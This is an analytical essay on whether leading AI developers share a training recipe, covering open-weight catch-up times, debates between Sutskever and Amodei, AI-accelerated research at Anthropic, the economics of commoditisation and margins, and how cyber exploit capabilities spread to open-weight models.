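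In the first era, Llama 2 70B scored 39.9 and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7. Meta closed the gap with Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, about 17 months after OpenAI released GPT-3.5 Turbo to developers. In the reasoning era, DeepSeek's R1 started only 12.1 points behind, and its R1-0528 update closed the gap 8.5 months after o1-preview's release. In the agentic era, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 overtook Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 overtook GPT-5.2 after six months.

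The catch-up times cover only three eras, and three unrelated numbers would come out in falling order one time in six. The size of the last drop also depends on which closed model is the target. With GPT-5.2, which did better than Opus 4.5 on the chosen tests, the time fell by about 30% rather than by half. The long first catch-up time also depends partly on which models are compared. DeepSeek-V3 came within 1.4 points of GPT-4o, an early-scaling model, in December 2024, about seven months after GPT-4o's release. That was faster than the catch-up in the reasoning era.

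Researchers who used the same tests throughout have not found that the lag between open and closed models halved. Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag rose from three months to four, and the gap measured in *How far behind are open models?* has grown since R1.

Both findings can be right, because overtaking the model that opened an era isn't the same as reaching the current frontier. Closed laboratories now release models much more often. Dividing each catch-up time by Cloutier and colleagues' average interval between closed releases gives a different picture:

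| Closed model | Open-weight model that matched it | Months taken | Days between closed releases | Closed releases in that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B | 17 | 213 | 2.4 |
| o1-preview | DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 8.5 | 120 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 | 51 | 2.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | GLM-5.2 | 6 | 51 | 3.6 |

Counted in closed releases, open-weight developers are catching up no faster than before, although each release may now be a smaller step.

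The halving also can't go on for long if it depends on copying. Another halving would cut the catch-up time to two and a half to three months, about as long as Epoch AI assumes a training run takes. A rival that began work only after seeing a new model would have no time to figure out how that model worked.

The agentic era probably didn't start with a new training method either. Cloutier and colleagues date it from Opus 4.5 because of the model's reliability, and give much of the credit to Claude Code, the software it ran in. GPT-5.2 scored higher but was less pleasant to use. Only the reasoning era clearly began with a new training method, and that method had a large effect. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability measures and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models.

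### Will research decide again?

Sutskever, who now runs Safe Superintelligence (SSI), thinks the industry needs another change of that kind. In Patel's *Ilya Sutskever* (November 2025), he described 2012 to 2020 as an age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling. He said companies liked scaling because it carried little risk. Adding compute and data made the model better, whereas a team of researchers might find nothing. So everyone did the same thing, and the field ended up with more companies than ideas. Sutskever agrees with the thesis that compute is a big differentiator while everyone works within one paradigm, but he doubts that the paradigm will last.

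Sutskever's main complaint was that models generalise much worse than people do. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. A second student practises for 100 hours, does nearly as well, and will probably have the better career. He expected the current approach to "go some distance and then peter out," and thought a system that learns as well as a human was 5 to 20 years away.

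Sutskever also argued that a good idea doesn't need the most compute. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep-learning boom, ran on two GPUs, and no experiment in the original Transformer paper used more than 64. Patel objected that people accepted the Transformer only after it had worked at larger and larger scales, and asked how SSI would know which of its ideas was the next Transformer. Sutskever replied that the big companies use much of their compute to serve customers, so SSI, with $3 billion, was less far behind them in research compute than it seemed. Patel pointed to estimates that OpenAI spent $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone, and Sutskever said that OpenAI divided this among many projects.

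Both arguments are partly right. Many of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue took little compute to find, but the catalogue leaves out the later tests on large models.

Amodei, who says that only compute, data and a few other factors matter, takes nearly the opposite view. In Patel's *Dario Amodei*, he accepted that models need far more text than a person ever reads, and called this a real puzzle that probably doesn't matter. He expected broad RL to bring general skills, and a trained model can already learn a good deal from material in its context. Amodei thought these two kinds of learning might be enough for what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center". He was 90% confident of getting there within ten years, and his hunch was one to three years. He said Anthropic was also working on models that keep learning on the job.

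If Sutskever is right, gains from the present recipe should level off at all the companies at about the same time, and the next big advance should come from a method that most of them aren't using. If Amodei is right, larger and broader training should keep producing gains without such a method.

So far, events in 2026 have fit Amodei's view better than Sutskever's. Progress hasn't flattened, and no company with little compute has taken the lead with a different approach. SSI had raised $7 billion by late August but had not released a model, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). It evidently wants a lot of compute too, since SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) reported in July that it would get Nvidia's newest systems. But one year is a short test of a forecast that extends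 to 20 years, and Sutskever did say that the current approach would keep improving for a while.

Some evidence also counts against Amodei's view. METR studied Anthropic's research in the autumn and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the company's recent acceleration. Better data, which is on Amodei's list, might explain it, but so might better techniques. Some of the year's new techniques also came from companies with less compute. Multi-teacher distillation, for example, appeared first at an open developer, though nobody gained a large lead by using it.

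The two disagree less about what happens after an invention. Sutskever told Patel that when one company succeeds with a new approach, its rivals won't know how it works but will know that "something different is possible." He expected them to reach similar technical methods eventually and to compete on price. That is roughly what happened after o1. So even in his view, the recipes would differ for a time and then become similar again.

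### Models that laboratories keep to themselves

This cycle depends on rivals seeing the new model or at least hearing about it. A lab that keeps its best model private could be using a different recipe without outsiders noticing.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had not released. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, October 2026) reported that they contained solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz added in *New Math from OpenAI* that the company had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The manuscripts are good evidence of the model's ability, but readers can't tell from them whether that ability came from a new training method, a larger run of the usual kind or a lot of RL on mathematics.

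OpenAI had done this before. In February, it ran an internal model on ten research-level problems (OpenAI, *Our First Proof submissions*, 2026). In May, another internal model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points in the plane (OpenAI, 2026). In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results from an internal version of Astra. Finding the solutions took only about $2,000 worth of tokens at the prices OpenAI charged for its Sol model, so the results did not come simply from spending heavily to let a familiar model think for longer.

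GPT-6 Astra became publicly available about five weeks after those August results. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) noted that Anthropic and Google had also reported mathematical advances with AI, so OpenAI was not the only developer with such models.

Five weeks is a minimum, because OpenAI must have had the model before it had the results. The delay can be much longer than the three and a half months between Anthropic's internal release of Mythos Preview and the public release of Fable 5. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI took 218 days to release GPT-4 after it finished training the model. At Amodei's growth rates, effective compute grows by a factor of about 4.4 in that time. A private lead of that size matters, but ordinary progress is enough to produce it without a secret recipe.

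### Using AI to speed up AI research

A laboratory can also use its private model to help develop the next one. If this makes its researchers much faster, the laboratory may find methods that its rivals don't have, and the recipes could diverge even though all the laboratories started with the same one.

In February 2026, Amodei estimated that coding models made Anthropic's overall progress 15–20% faster, up from perhaps 5% six months earlier. Patel asked why the leading companies still kept changing places, when the one with the best coding model should have pulled away. Amodei answered that the effect had only just become large enough to notice and that the advantage was "gradually growing". He also admitted that Anthropic could not fully prevent competitors from using its models in their own work. In April, Epoch AI also thought the gains were noticeable but not decisive. It warned that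 they could widen the gap between rich and poor developers even if the compute gap stayed the same. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, also thought AI had made researchers more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress greatly.

The best evidence since then is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, compute and staff. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports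 that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's main estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate of improvement, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This estimate uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the index might have understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

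Anthropic's own figures were close to METR's. The company said in a public report in August that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." METR calculated from the private version that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also considered it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

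Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." This is relevant to the thesis because it shows that at least one leading laboratory believes it knows things worth hiding from the others.

#### Do rivals speed up too?

If the leader alone had sped up, the lag should have grown quickly. If a follower is four months behind when the leader doubles its pace, and the follower's pace doesn't change, then a year later the follower's best model will match what the leader had eight months earlier. The follower will need another 16 months to reach the leader's current level. But about a year after the start of the acceleration METR measured, the lag on the usual indexes was still three to five months. The simplest explanation is that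 the followers sped up too, though METR's figure may be too high, or benchmark targeting may hide part of the gap.

Developers can pay for their rivals' models, openly or through intermediaries, and Cloutier and colleagues think that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the same coding jobs as the closed models. The leader's advantage is therefore the difference between its newest tools and the slightly older ones its rivals use. On Amodei's February figures, a rival with six-month-old tools would have had a 5% speed-up when Anthropic had 15–20%, a difference that would have made the rival about a tenth slower than Anthropic.

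That difference will grow if each generation of models speeds up research much more than the last. A company with more chips can also run more copies of its model on research, so this advantage depends partly on compute. The leading closed laboratories are still close to one another. *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that GPT-6.2 Astra equalled Claude Fable 5.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index in November. If Anthropic's research is speeding up on its own, OpenAI's public models haven't yet visibly fallen behind.

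### A secret worth ten times the compute

A model's scores alone would not show whether its developer had a much better training method or had simply used more compute. Suppose that most leading laboratories train their best models with 10²⁶ FLOP. One laboratory, East, uses the same amount but has found a method that makes each operation ten times as effective, and keeps it secret for a year. Another, West, uses the ordinary method with 10²⁷ FLOP. Both have 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute, and their models get the same scores.

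| What outsiders can observe | East, with the secret method | West, with more compute |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores | well ahead | equally far ahead |
| Chips and electricity for training | about the same as rivals | about ten times as much |
| Size of the best model | ordinary | about three times as large |
| Small models trained without a teacher | well ahead | ordinary |
| How rivals catch up | by learning the method | by getting more chips |

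The third row follows from Chinchilla scaling, which divides extra compute about equally between a larger model and more data. With ten times the compute, West would use about √10 (3.2) times as many parameters and tokens, so its model would cost roughly three times as much to run. East's model would cost no more to run than anyone else's, although East could charge West's price and keep the difference. The fourth row assumes that the method works at every scale. If it helps only in very large runs, as Gundlach and colleagues found for some important improvements, East's small models would look ordinary too.

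Test scores alone could easily mislead an outsider. Someone who estimated training compute from scores, as Epoch AI did for GPT-4o, would credit East with 10²⁷ FLOP that it never used. To tell the two laboratories apart, an outsider would need independent evidence about their chips, such as the size of their data centres or the length of their training runs.

Todd suggests watching the price of compute, which should rise if algorithms improve quickly relative to the supply of chips. A price rise might reveal a method that had spread through the industry. A method known only to East would be harder to detect, because East would be the only buyer for whom each chip was worth ten times as much. East would also have a strong reason to buy more chips, and it might eventually look like West.

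East could hide its method better by not using it to get ahead of its rivals. It could use 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model that only matches theirs, and spend the other nine tenths of its compute budget on experiments. To outsiders, East would look like an ordinary laboratory that released models unusually often or made unusually high profits.

The difference would be clearest in how long each lead lasted. DeepSeek released R1 four months after o1, so East might lose most of its advantage within months of a leak. West would keep its lead until its rivals had more chips, and Amodei told Patel that building or reserving data centres takes a year or two.

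Keeping the method secret for a year would be hard. Before o1, OpenAI had published research on rewarding each step of a model's reasoning and had hired Noam Brown, and Cloutier and colleagues say both pointed towards reasoning. By mid-2024, every major laboratory was publishing work on using extra compute when models answer. But Sutskever refused to explain to Patel his ideas for making models generalise, because "not all machine learning ideas are discussed freely."

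The public models of late 2026 show no sign of a laboratory like East. At Amodei's growth rates, a tenfold advantage would equal about 11 months of progress, or about 13 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are level on the index. One of their developers could still have a much better method if it also had much less compute, or had so far used the method only on unreleased models.

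## What a shared recipe would mean for competitive advantage

If every developer can use the same training methods, none of them can count on those methods for a lasting profit. The business results of 2026 are consistent with that, but they don't support the further claim that AI models are becoming interchangeable goods whose sellers barely cover their costs. Anthropic's best models are only months ahead of what anyone can download, yet its revenue was running at about $81 billion a year by the end of October. It has to keep buying more compute to stay ahead, and its profits so far have been thin and erratic.

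### The commoditisation argument

A commodity is a good, such as wheat, that people buy on price alone because one seller's product is as good as another's. The argument that AI models are becoming commodities has three steps:

1. If developers share a method, rivals can build a model as good as the leader's.
2. If customers can get an equally good model elsewhere, competition pushes the price down towards the cost of running it.
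3. Lasting profit must therefore come from something that rivals can't copy as easily as a training method.

People in the industry call a lasting competitive advantage a moat. The best-known early argument that leading AI developers lack one is a memo by a Google researcher, "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI", which leaked in May 2023. The researcher wrote that outside developers, starting from a leaked Meta model, were doing for $100 what Google struggled to do for $10 million, and that customers would not pay for a restricted model when a free one was about as good.

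The memo was one employee's opinion, and its claim about capability was premature. In Cloutier and colleagues' tests, no open-weight model matched GPT-3.5 Turbo until July 2024. The memo's prediction about customers has been less accurate still. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic's revenue grew from zero to $100 million in 2023. By 31 October 2026, its run rate, which projects recent revenue over a full year, was about $81 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

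Grogan (2026) revived the argument in March in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, writing that pretraining is "not a durable competitive moat" because most of the text comes from the public internet and developers have published the techniques that make training efficient. This is a fair reading of pretraining, but Grogan relied heavily on a reported cost of under $6 million for DeepSeek-R1. That is roughly what the final training run of the underlying V3 model would cost at $2 per GPU-hour. It excludes earlier experiments, so a newcomer would have to spend far more.

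Grogan also thought the valuations of companies like Anthropic were "structurally compromised". Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February, and by late October they expected it to be worth $1.8–2.0 trillion when it went public. They may be wrong, but a company without a moat in pretraining can still prosper if it has one elsewhere.

### Matching the scores and matching the product

The first step of the argument has a problem, because people may prefer to work with a model that scores lower on benchmarks. In August, Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on their own set of tests, yet SemiAnalysis's staff preferred Fable for their daily work. They explained that Anthropic had built better software around its model, such as Claude Code, and that developers can train for public benchmarks. This is one office's preference, but it goes against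 that office's own test results.

Even a visible difference in scores can be worth more than it seems. Amazon's open-weight model Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test, against 85% for Claude Opus 5.5, at a tenth of the cost, as The Rundown AI reported in *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (December 2026). Which is the better buy depends on what a failure costs. Suppose an attempt by Opus costs $1, an attempt by Ergo costs 10 cents, and each failure costs the customer *F* dollars in checking and repair. The expected costs per task are then

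Opus: 1 + 0.15 × *F*

Ergo: 0.10 + 0.35 × *F*.

The two are equal when *F* is $4.50. That pays for three minutes of an engineer's time at $90 an hour, so for work that people have to check, the model that is ten times as expensive is usually cheaper overall.

The result changes if software can detect failures automatically, because a customer could then run Ergo a second time on the tasks it failed. If the attempts were independent, Ergo would solve 88% of the tasks for at most a fifth of Opus's price. In practice, a model often makes the same mistake twice, so the share solved would be lower. Still, cheap models should win customers first for tasks that are easy to check, and developers of leading models can charge a large premium for the rest.

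### Prices, market shares and margins

Mozilla calculates that the price of the cheapest model as good as GPT-4 fell about 60-fold in 45 months, or roughly threefold a year. The second step implies such a fall for an old capability that many companies can now supply. But better methods and chips have also made such models cheaper to run, so the fall in price doesn't show that profits have shrunk.

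The newest capability is much less of a commodity. According to Mozilla, the best open-weight model in September was three points behind the closed leader on the Intelligence Index at 60% of its price, and two points behind Fable 5 at 30% of Fable's price. If both comparisons used the same open-weight model, the closed leader scored a point higher than Fable 5 at half the price. Customers were evidently paying for something the index doesn't measure. These prices are per token, so a model at 30% of the price that writes twice as many tokens costs 60% as much per task.

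Prices also rise. DeepSeek raised its output price by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6 on 16 August, which Mozilla lists as the first such increase for an open-weight model. On 10 September it released V4.1 Flash and cut prices again, according to 钛媒体's *智谱和MiniMax，进入“低价增长”时代*, a Chinese article on the effect of falling prices on Zhipu and MiniMax.

Open-weight models already have a large share of one part of the market. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, eight of the ten most used models by tokens in August had open weights. DeepSeek also overtook Google that month as the developer with the most requests. These shares overstate open-weight models' position in the whole market, because OpenRouter's customers probably care more than most about comparing prices, and large companies often buy directly from a developer. Volumes are also large outside OpenRouter. Cloutier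 and colleagues report that Fireworks, a hosting company, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI's API handled at the end of March.

Revenue is divided very differently:

| Company | Revenue, first half of 2026 | Adjusted profit or loss | Per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $16.3 billion | +$1.62 billion | +$0.10 |
| Zhipu | $142 million | −$292 million | −$2.06 |
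| MiniMax | $117 million | −$293 million | −$2.51 |

The Anthropic figures come from *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026), an analysis of the company's share prospectus. Zhipu, also called Z.ai, has its revenue reported in The Information's *Chinese AI Model Firm Z.ai’s API Sales Surge in First Half* and its loss, in yuan, in 北京商报's *透视大模型双雄中报* (2026). MiniMax's results are from 钛媒体's *MiniMax’s Enterprise Revenue Surges as Model Companies Chase Sustainable Scale* (2026). Anthropic's revenue was about 115 times Zhipu's. The profit comparison is rough because Anthropic's figure is an operating profit and the other two are net losses, but no accounting difference could explain a gap this wide.

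Gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service, is a better test of whether competition has pushed prices down to cost. Zhipu's fell from 50.0% to 26.4% in a year, and MiniMax's was 17.9%, according to 虎嗅网's *国产大模型双雄，狭路相逢智谱胜？* (2026). Both are low, but Zhipu attributes its decline mainly to a shift from mostly installing models on customers' own machines to mostly charging for use over the internet, a newer business with lower margins. MiniMax's margin was higher than a year before, though well below the 33.7% of the previous half-year.

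Both companies are also growing fast. MiniMax told investors that its annual recurring revenue had passed $800 million in August, several times its rate in the first half of the year. That is still about 1% of Anthropic's run rate two months later.

Anthropic has faced some pressure on prices. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports from the updated prospectus that price cuts on new models and negotiated discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Revenue still rose from $11.6 billion to $17 billion, only about 3% less than it would have been without the cuts and discounts.

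### How a few laboratories could stay profitable

Amodei, by contrast, told Patel that he expects three or perhaps four large sellers, as in cloud computing, because few companies can raise the money and assemble the skills to compete. He argued that a newcomer with $100 billion would have to bet it all on matching the incumbents, and that its entry would reduce the profits it hoped to earn.

He illustrated the finances with made-up numbers. A laboratory buys $100 billion of compute a year and uses half of it to train models. The other half serves customers, who pay $150 billion, leaving a profit of $50 billion. In general, if *s* is the share of compute that goes to training and *m* is the gross margin on serving customers, then

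revenue = compute × (1 − *s*) / (1 − *m*).

The company makes money, before salaries and other costs, only if *m* is greater than *s*. This shows how much depends on margins. If Amodei's laboratory had the gross margins of the Chinese companies and still put half its compute into training, it would lose a great deal:

| Gross margin | Revenue from $50 billion of serving | Result after $100 billion of compute |
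|---|---|---|
| 67% (Amodei's example) | $150 billion | +$50 billion |
| 50% | $100 billion | 0 |
| 26.4% (Zhipu) | $68 billion | −$32 billion |
| 17.9% (MiniMax) | $61 billion | −$39 billion |

A developer with low margins must either train less or keep finding investors. Falling prices would therefore reduce both a leading laboratory's margins and what it could spend on its next model.

Amodei distinguished a model's profit from the company's. In another invented example, a model costs $1 billion to train and $1 billion to run, and brings in $4 billion, so it earns $2 billion over its life. But the company reports a loss because it is already spending $10 billion on the next model. He expected the losses to end when training budgets stop growing so quickly.

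Why wouldn't three sellers undercut one another until the margin vanished? Amodei appealed to the Cournot model, a standard piece of economics in which each company decides how much to supply and the market then sets the price. With *n* equal sellers of identical products, the margin is

*m* = 1 / (*n* × *e*),

where *e* is the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1%. If *e* is 1, three sellers have a margin of 33% and ten sellers have 10%. So a small number of sellers does protect profits, but 33% is only half the margin in Amodei's example. The rest would have to come from differences between the models, which he also expects, or from customers who hardly react to price.

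The model also assumes that capacity limits what each company can sell. This assumption fits an industry that orders data centres years ahead and was short of chips in 2026. If two companies had identical AI models and plenty of idle chips, either could win the other's customers by charging slightly less, and prices would fall to cost. Margins could therefore shrink once the data centres now on order are running.

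Patel objected that a laboratory's margin depends on how good the alternative is. A company that stopped training new models might stay profitable for two months, he said, and then lose its advantage. Amodei replied that high entry costs would keep margins above zero. The comparison with cloud computing is weakest here, because Moonshot gives away the weights of Kimi K3 and nobody gives away a working data centre. A company that only wants to host the model doesn't have to pay for the training. High entry costs therefore protect only the newest models, which open-weight developers haven't matched yet.

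Amodei thought that profits would also vary with errors in forecasting demand. A laboratory that underestimates demand has too little compute for research but a large profit, and one that overestimates it has the reverse. Anthropic's accounts fit this quite well. Its adjusted operating margin, which leaves out stock-based pay and charitable charges, was about −12% in the first quarter (as implied by the half-year total), 19% in the second and 15% in the third. Anthropic blamed much of the third-quarter decline on compute it had bought at short notice, which cost significantly more than compute under its long-term contracts.

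### Advantages beyond the training method

#### Compute and money

Anthropic's $65 billion funding round in May was nearly 19 times the $3.5 billion that Moonshot raised in July, as reported in *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026). A good model helps a company raise money; Moonshot had planned to raise only $1–2 billion before Kimi K3 came out. But the company also needs chips to serve everyone who wants to use the model. Days after announcing Kimi K3, Moonshot stopped accepting new users, according to 钛媒体's *ARR 3亿美元的Kimi，为什么还在追着投资人要钱？*, presumably because it couldn't serve them all.

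This advantage can reinforce itself, because revenue from a leading model pays for the compute to train the next one. Mertens and colleagues used regressions to attribute most of the performance at the frontier to compute, and concluded that staying in the lead requires ever more of it. They also thought that a more efficient developer can profit because it has lower costs than competitors charging the same price.

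Spending on compute is also a gamble. Anthropic has committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and expects to incur $451.6 billion of that by the end of 2030. That averages over $100 billion a year, more than its present run rate. Tully calculates that Anthropic can't cancel about $441 billion of its main contracts. If rivals matched its models sooner than expected and prices fell, the contracts that now give it an advantage could become a burden.

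#### Data and RL environments

Developers could all draw on much the same public text for pretraining, but SemiAnalysis wrote in January that they don't all have access to the same data for RL. More than 35 companies had emerged to build RL environments, usually for one to three customers each and often under exclusive contracts. Anthropic was working with over a dozen of them. OpenAI used fewer suppliers but spent more on data overall, and was building its own team to replace some of its suppliers.

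The simplest environments are too cheap to keep a serious rival out. A working copy of a website costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds. Three hundred would cost $6 million, about a thousandth of what Anthropic spent on compute in the second quarter. Coding tasks can be even cheaper. One automated process filtered 450,000 proposed changes to public software projects on GitHub down to 21,336 usable tasks. DeepSeek trained V3.2 on 24,667 tasks that also came from GitHub.

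Expert labour costs much more. SemiAnalysis estimated that Surge, which hires professionals to write and grade tasks, was taking in close to $1 billion a year. Laboratories keep secret what data they buy. Several of them mostly stopped buying from the data company Scale AI after Meta absorbed most of it, so that Meta wouldn't learn which data they wanted.

But suppliers also weaken this advantage. SemiAnalysis believes Surge sells environments to Moonshot and Zhipu, and that access to such environments greatly improved Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. It also suspects Anthropic wants many competing suppliers so that environments become cheaper. If that works, environments will probably become cheaper for everyone else too.

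Records of how people use a product are harder to buy. Cursor can train on what programmers do in its editor, and Google can see how hundreds of millions of people use Docs, Sheets and Gmail. Google has also made Gmail harder to scrape, which hinders anyone trying to build a copy of it for training models. But SemiAnalysis thought internal politics had kept Google from making much use of its data.

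#### The software around the model

Cloutier and colleagues report that Anthropic's annual recurring revenue has grown by more than $65 billion since the general release of Claude Code in May 2025. That figure covers the whole company, so Claude Code doesn't account for all of the growth. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) nevertheless argues that Claude Code is the company's real moat. It puts Anthropic's share of the market for coding tools in large companies at 54%, and says that customers have built Claude Code into their testing and compliance systems too deeply to replace it just by switching models.

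Switching costs of this kind would survive even if every developer trained its models in the same way, but their size is uncertain. Wang Chao, a Chinese industry analyst, told 北京商报 that revenue from selling API access depends almost entirely on how capable the model is. An API customer may be able to change suppliers with a few lines of code, but switching would be much harder for a bank that has spent months getting Claude Code through its security review.

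#### The organisation of training teams

Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)* describes management skills that a developer can't acquire by downloading something. It draws on Lambert's work on Tülu 3 in 2024 and on conversations with people at leading laboratories. Good organisations keep the core modelling team small and let the people who run experiments tell managers what works. Bad ones train too many models at once, or include a team's work in the final model to keep the team happy.

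Even a mid-sized project like Tülu 3 involves many decisions. The team evaluated about 1,000 versions of its models over four to five months. Lambert thought that two to four engineers could apply the finished recipe, and that pushing the frontier takes ten times the resources of repeating well-documented work. A follower can therefore save a lot of money by using a published recipe, but won't learn from it how to develop the next one.

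The advantage of good organisation is hard to measure separately from its results, since outsiders tend to judge a laboratory well run because its models are good. Meta's recovery from Llama 4 to Muse Spark comes close to a test, because Lambert had described the company as still looking for the right culture. Organisation evidently matters a great deal, but a rich company can fix it in a year or two.

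#### Brand and trust

Mozilla's survey of developers suggests that many companies choose closed models for reasons other than ability. More respondents used open models (79%) than closed ones (71%), and half used both, but open models reached production 12 percentage points less often. As difficulties with open models, 27% named the cost of infrastructure and 26% named security, privacy or compliance, while only 17% said the models weren't good enough. Closed developers' services usually include security certifications and promises not to keep customers' data, protections that a company hosting its own model has to arrange itself.

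Mozilla campaigns for open software, so it has some interest in blaming the tools rather than the models. Hosting companies such as Fireworks can also provide much of what is missing. Customers don't always trust closed developers more. In February the US government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and excluded it from government contracts, a decision Anthropic challenged in court. Grogan argues that governments will prefer open weights because no supplier can withdraw them. Some private customers may prefer them for the same reason.

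### Which explanation fits best

Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute rose from about 70 cents in late 2025 to just over two dollars in the second quarter of 2026, while open-weight models stayed within months of the frontier. If models were already interchangeable, Anthropic's margins should have been falling towards those of Zhipu and MiniMax. Investors distinguish even between the Chinese developers, valuing Zhipu 4.6 times as highly as MiniMax though its revenue was only 1.2 times as large. 虎嗅网 attributes the higher valuation to Zhipu's better models.

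It is harder to tell whether customers pay Anthropic for a better model or for everything around it. The third quarter is the best evidence so far. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes it as a rough patch, when people disliked several of Anthropic's Opus models and OpenAI's Astra impressed them. Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from 144% to 47%. By the end of October, after it had released Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, its run rate was about a fifth higher than third-quarter revenue would imply. We would expect this pattern if customers pay mainly for a better model, though Mowshowitz also mentions seasonal effects and concerns about how long Anthropic keeps Fable users' data.

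But revenue grew by nearly half in a bad quarter, and the number of customers paying over $100,000 a year had risen from 950 in September 2025 to 11,900. Overall market growth explains some of this, and software and trust probably do too, by keeping customers until the next model arrives.

The best explanation of the figures is therefore a short but valuable lead, which advantages outside training make last longer commercially than on benchmarks. This is compatible with a shared recipe, because customers pay for a developer's current model while rivals are still catching up with its previous one. It is unclear how long this can continue. Anthropic has warned investors that its growth may slow sharply (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*). If open-weight models become good enough for most paid work, a lead of a few months could be worth much less, even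 if it doesn't get shorter.

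## What a shared recipe would mean for the spread of capabilities

If developers share a recipe, a capability that one developer achieves should soon appear at others. But it reaches the public only when someone publishes a model that has it and people can afford to run that model. In cybersecurity, where researchers have measured the spread most closely, the ability to write programs that break into software took about six months to reach the public in 2026. The ability to carry out more demanding attacks has spread less far.

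### Three events in the spread of a capability

People use "diffusion" for three different events:

1. A second developer builds a model with the capability.
2. Someone releases the weights of such a model.
3. Running the model becomes cheap enough for many people to use it.

A shared recipe directly speeds up only the second developer to reach a capability. A rival that already trains the same way still needs the right data, tasks and compute, but it doesn't have to invent a method.

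Companies choose whether to release their weights, and they change their minds. Epoch AI notes that Meta argued for open models in 2024 and later backed away from them, while Baidu moved toward them after DeepSeek released R1. A shared recipe still makes a release more likely because more companies could make one. If two developers have a capability and each independently has a one-in-five chance of publishing it, the chance that at least one does is 36%. With ten developers, it is 89%.

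The cost of running a model depends on chip prices and on how efficiently the model uses the chips. Shared methods improve efficiency, but chip prices would fall even if every lab trained differently.

### Claude Mythos Preview

An exploit is a program that uses a flaw in software to do something the software's makers meant to prevent, such as reading a user's private files. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026 largely because it was so good at writing exploits. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that their main concern was the model's ability to turn flaws into the parts of an attack and assemble them into a complete one. Under Project Glasswing, companies including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft used the model to look for flaws before attackers had anything similar. Claude Fable 5, a comparable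 model released to the public in June, had safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

A second developer made a similar jump in cyber capability much sooner than people expected. CFR's *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI* cited reports that OpenAI was about six months behind. But OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also appeared in April, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) counts both models among the largest jumps in cyber capability it has seen. The US government later tested both with their outer safeguards switched off. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 solved 70% of a set of hacking puzzles and Mythos Preview 66%, but that Mythos Preview was well ahead at writing exploits, by 57% to 41%.

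OpenAI can't have copied a model that Anthropic announced only weeks earlier, so the two companies must have been working towards the same abilities at the same time. We would expect this if they share a recipe, though it doesn't show how similar their methods were.

### Measuring the lag in cybersecurity

In July, AISI published its first public estimate of the open-weight lag in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI matched each open-weight model to the earlier closed model with the closest results and counted the months between their releases. By this measure, open-weight models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten for those released between January and September 2025.

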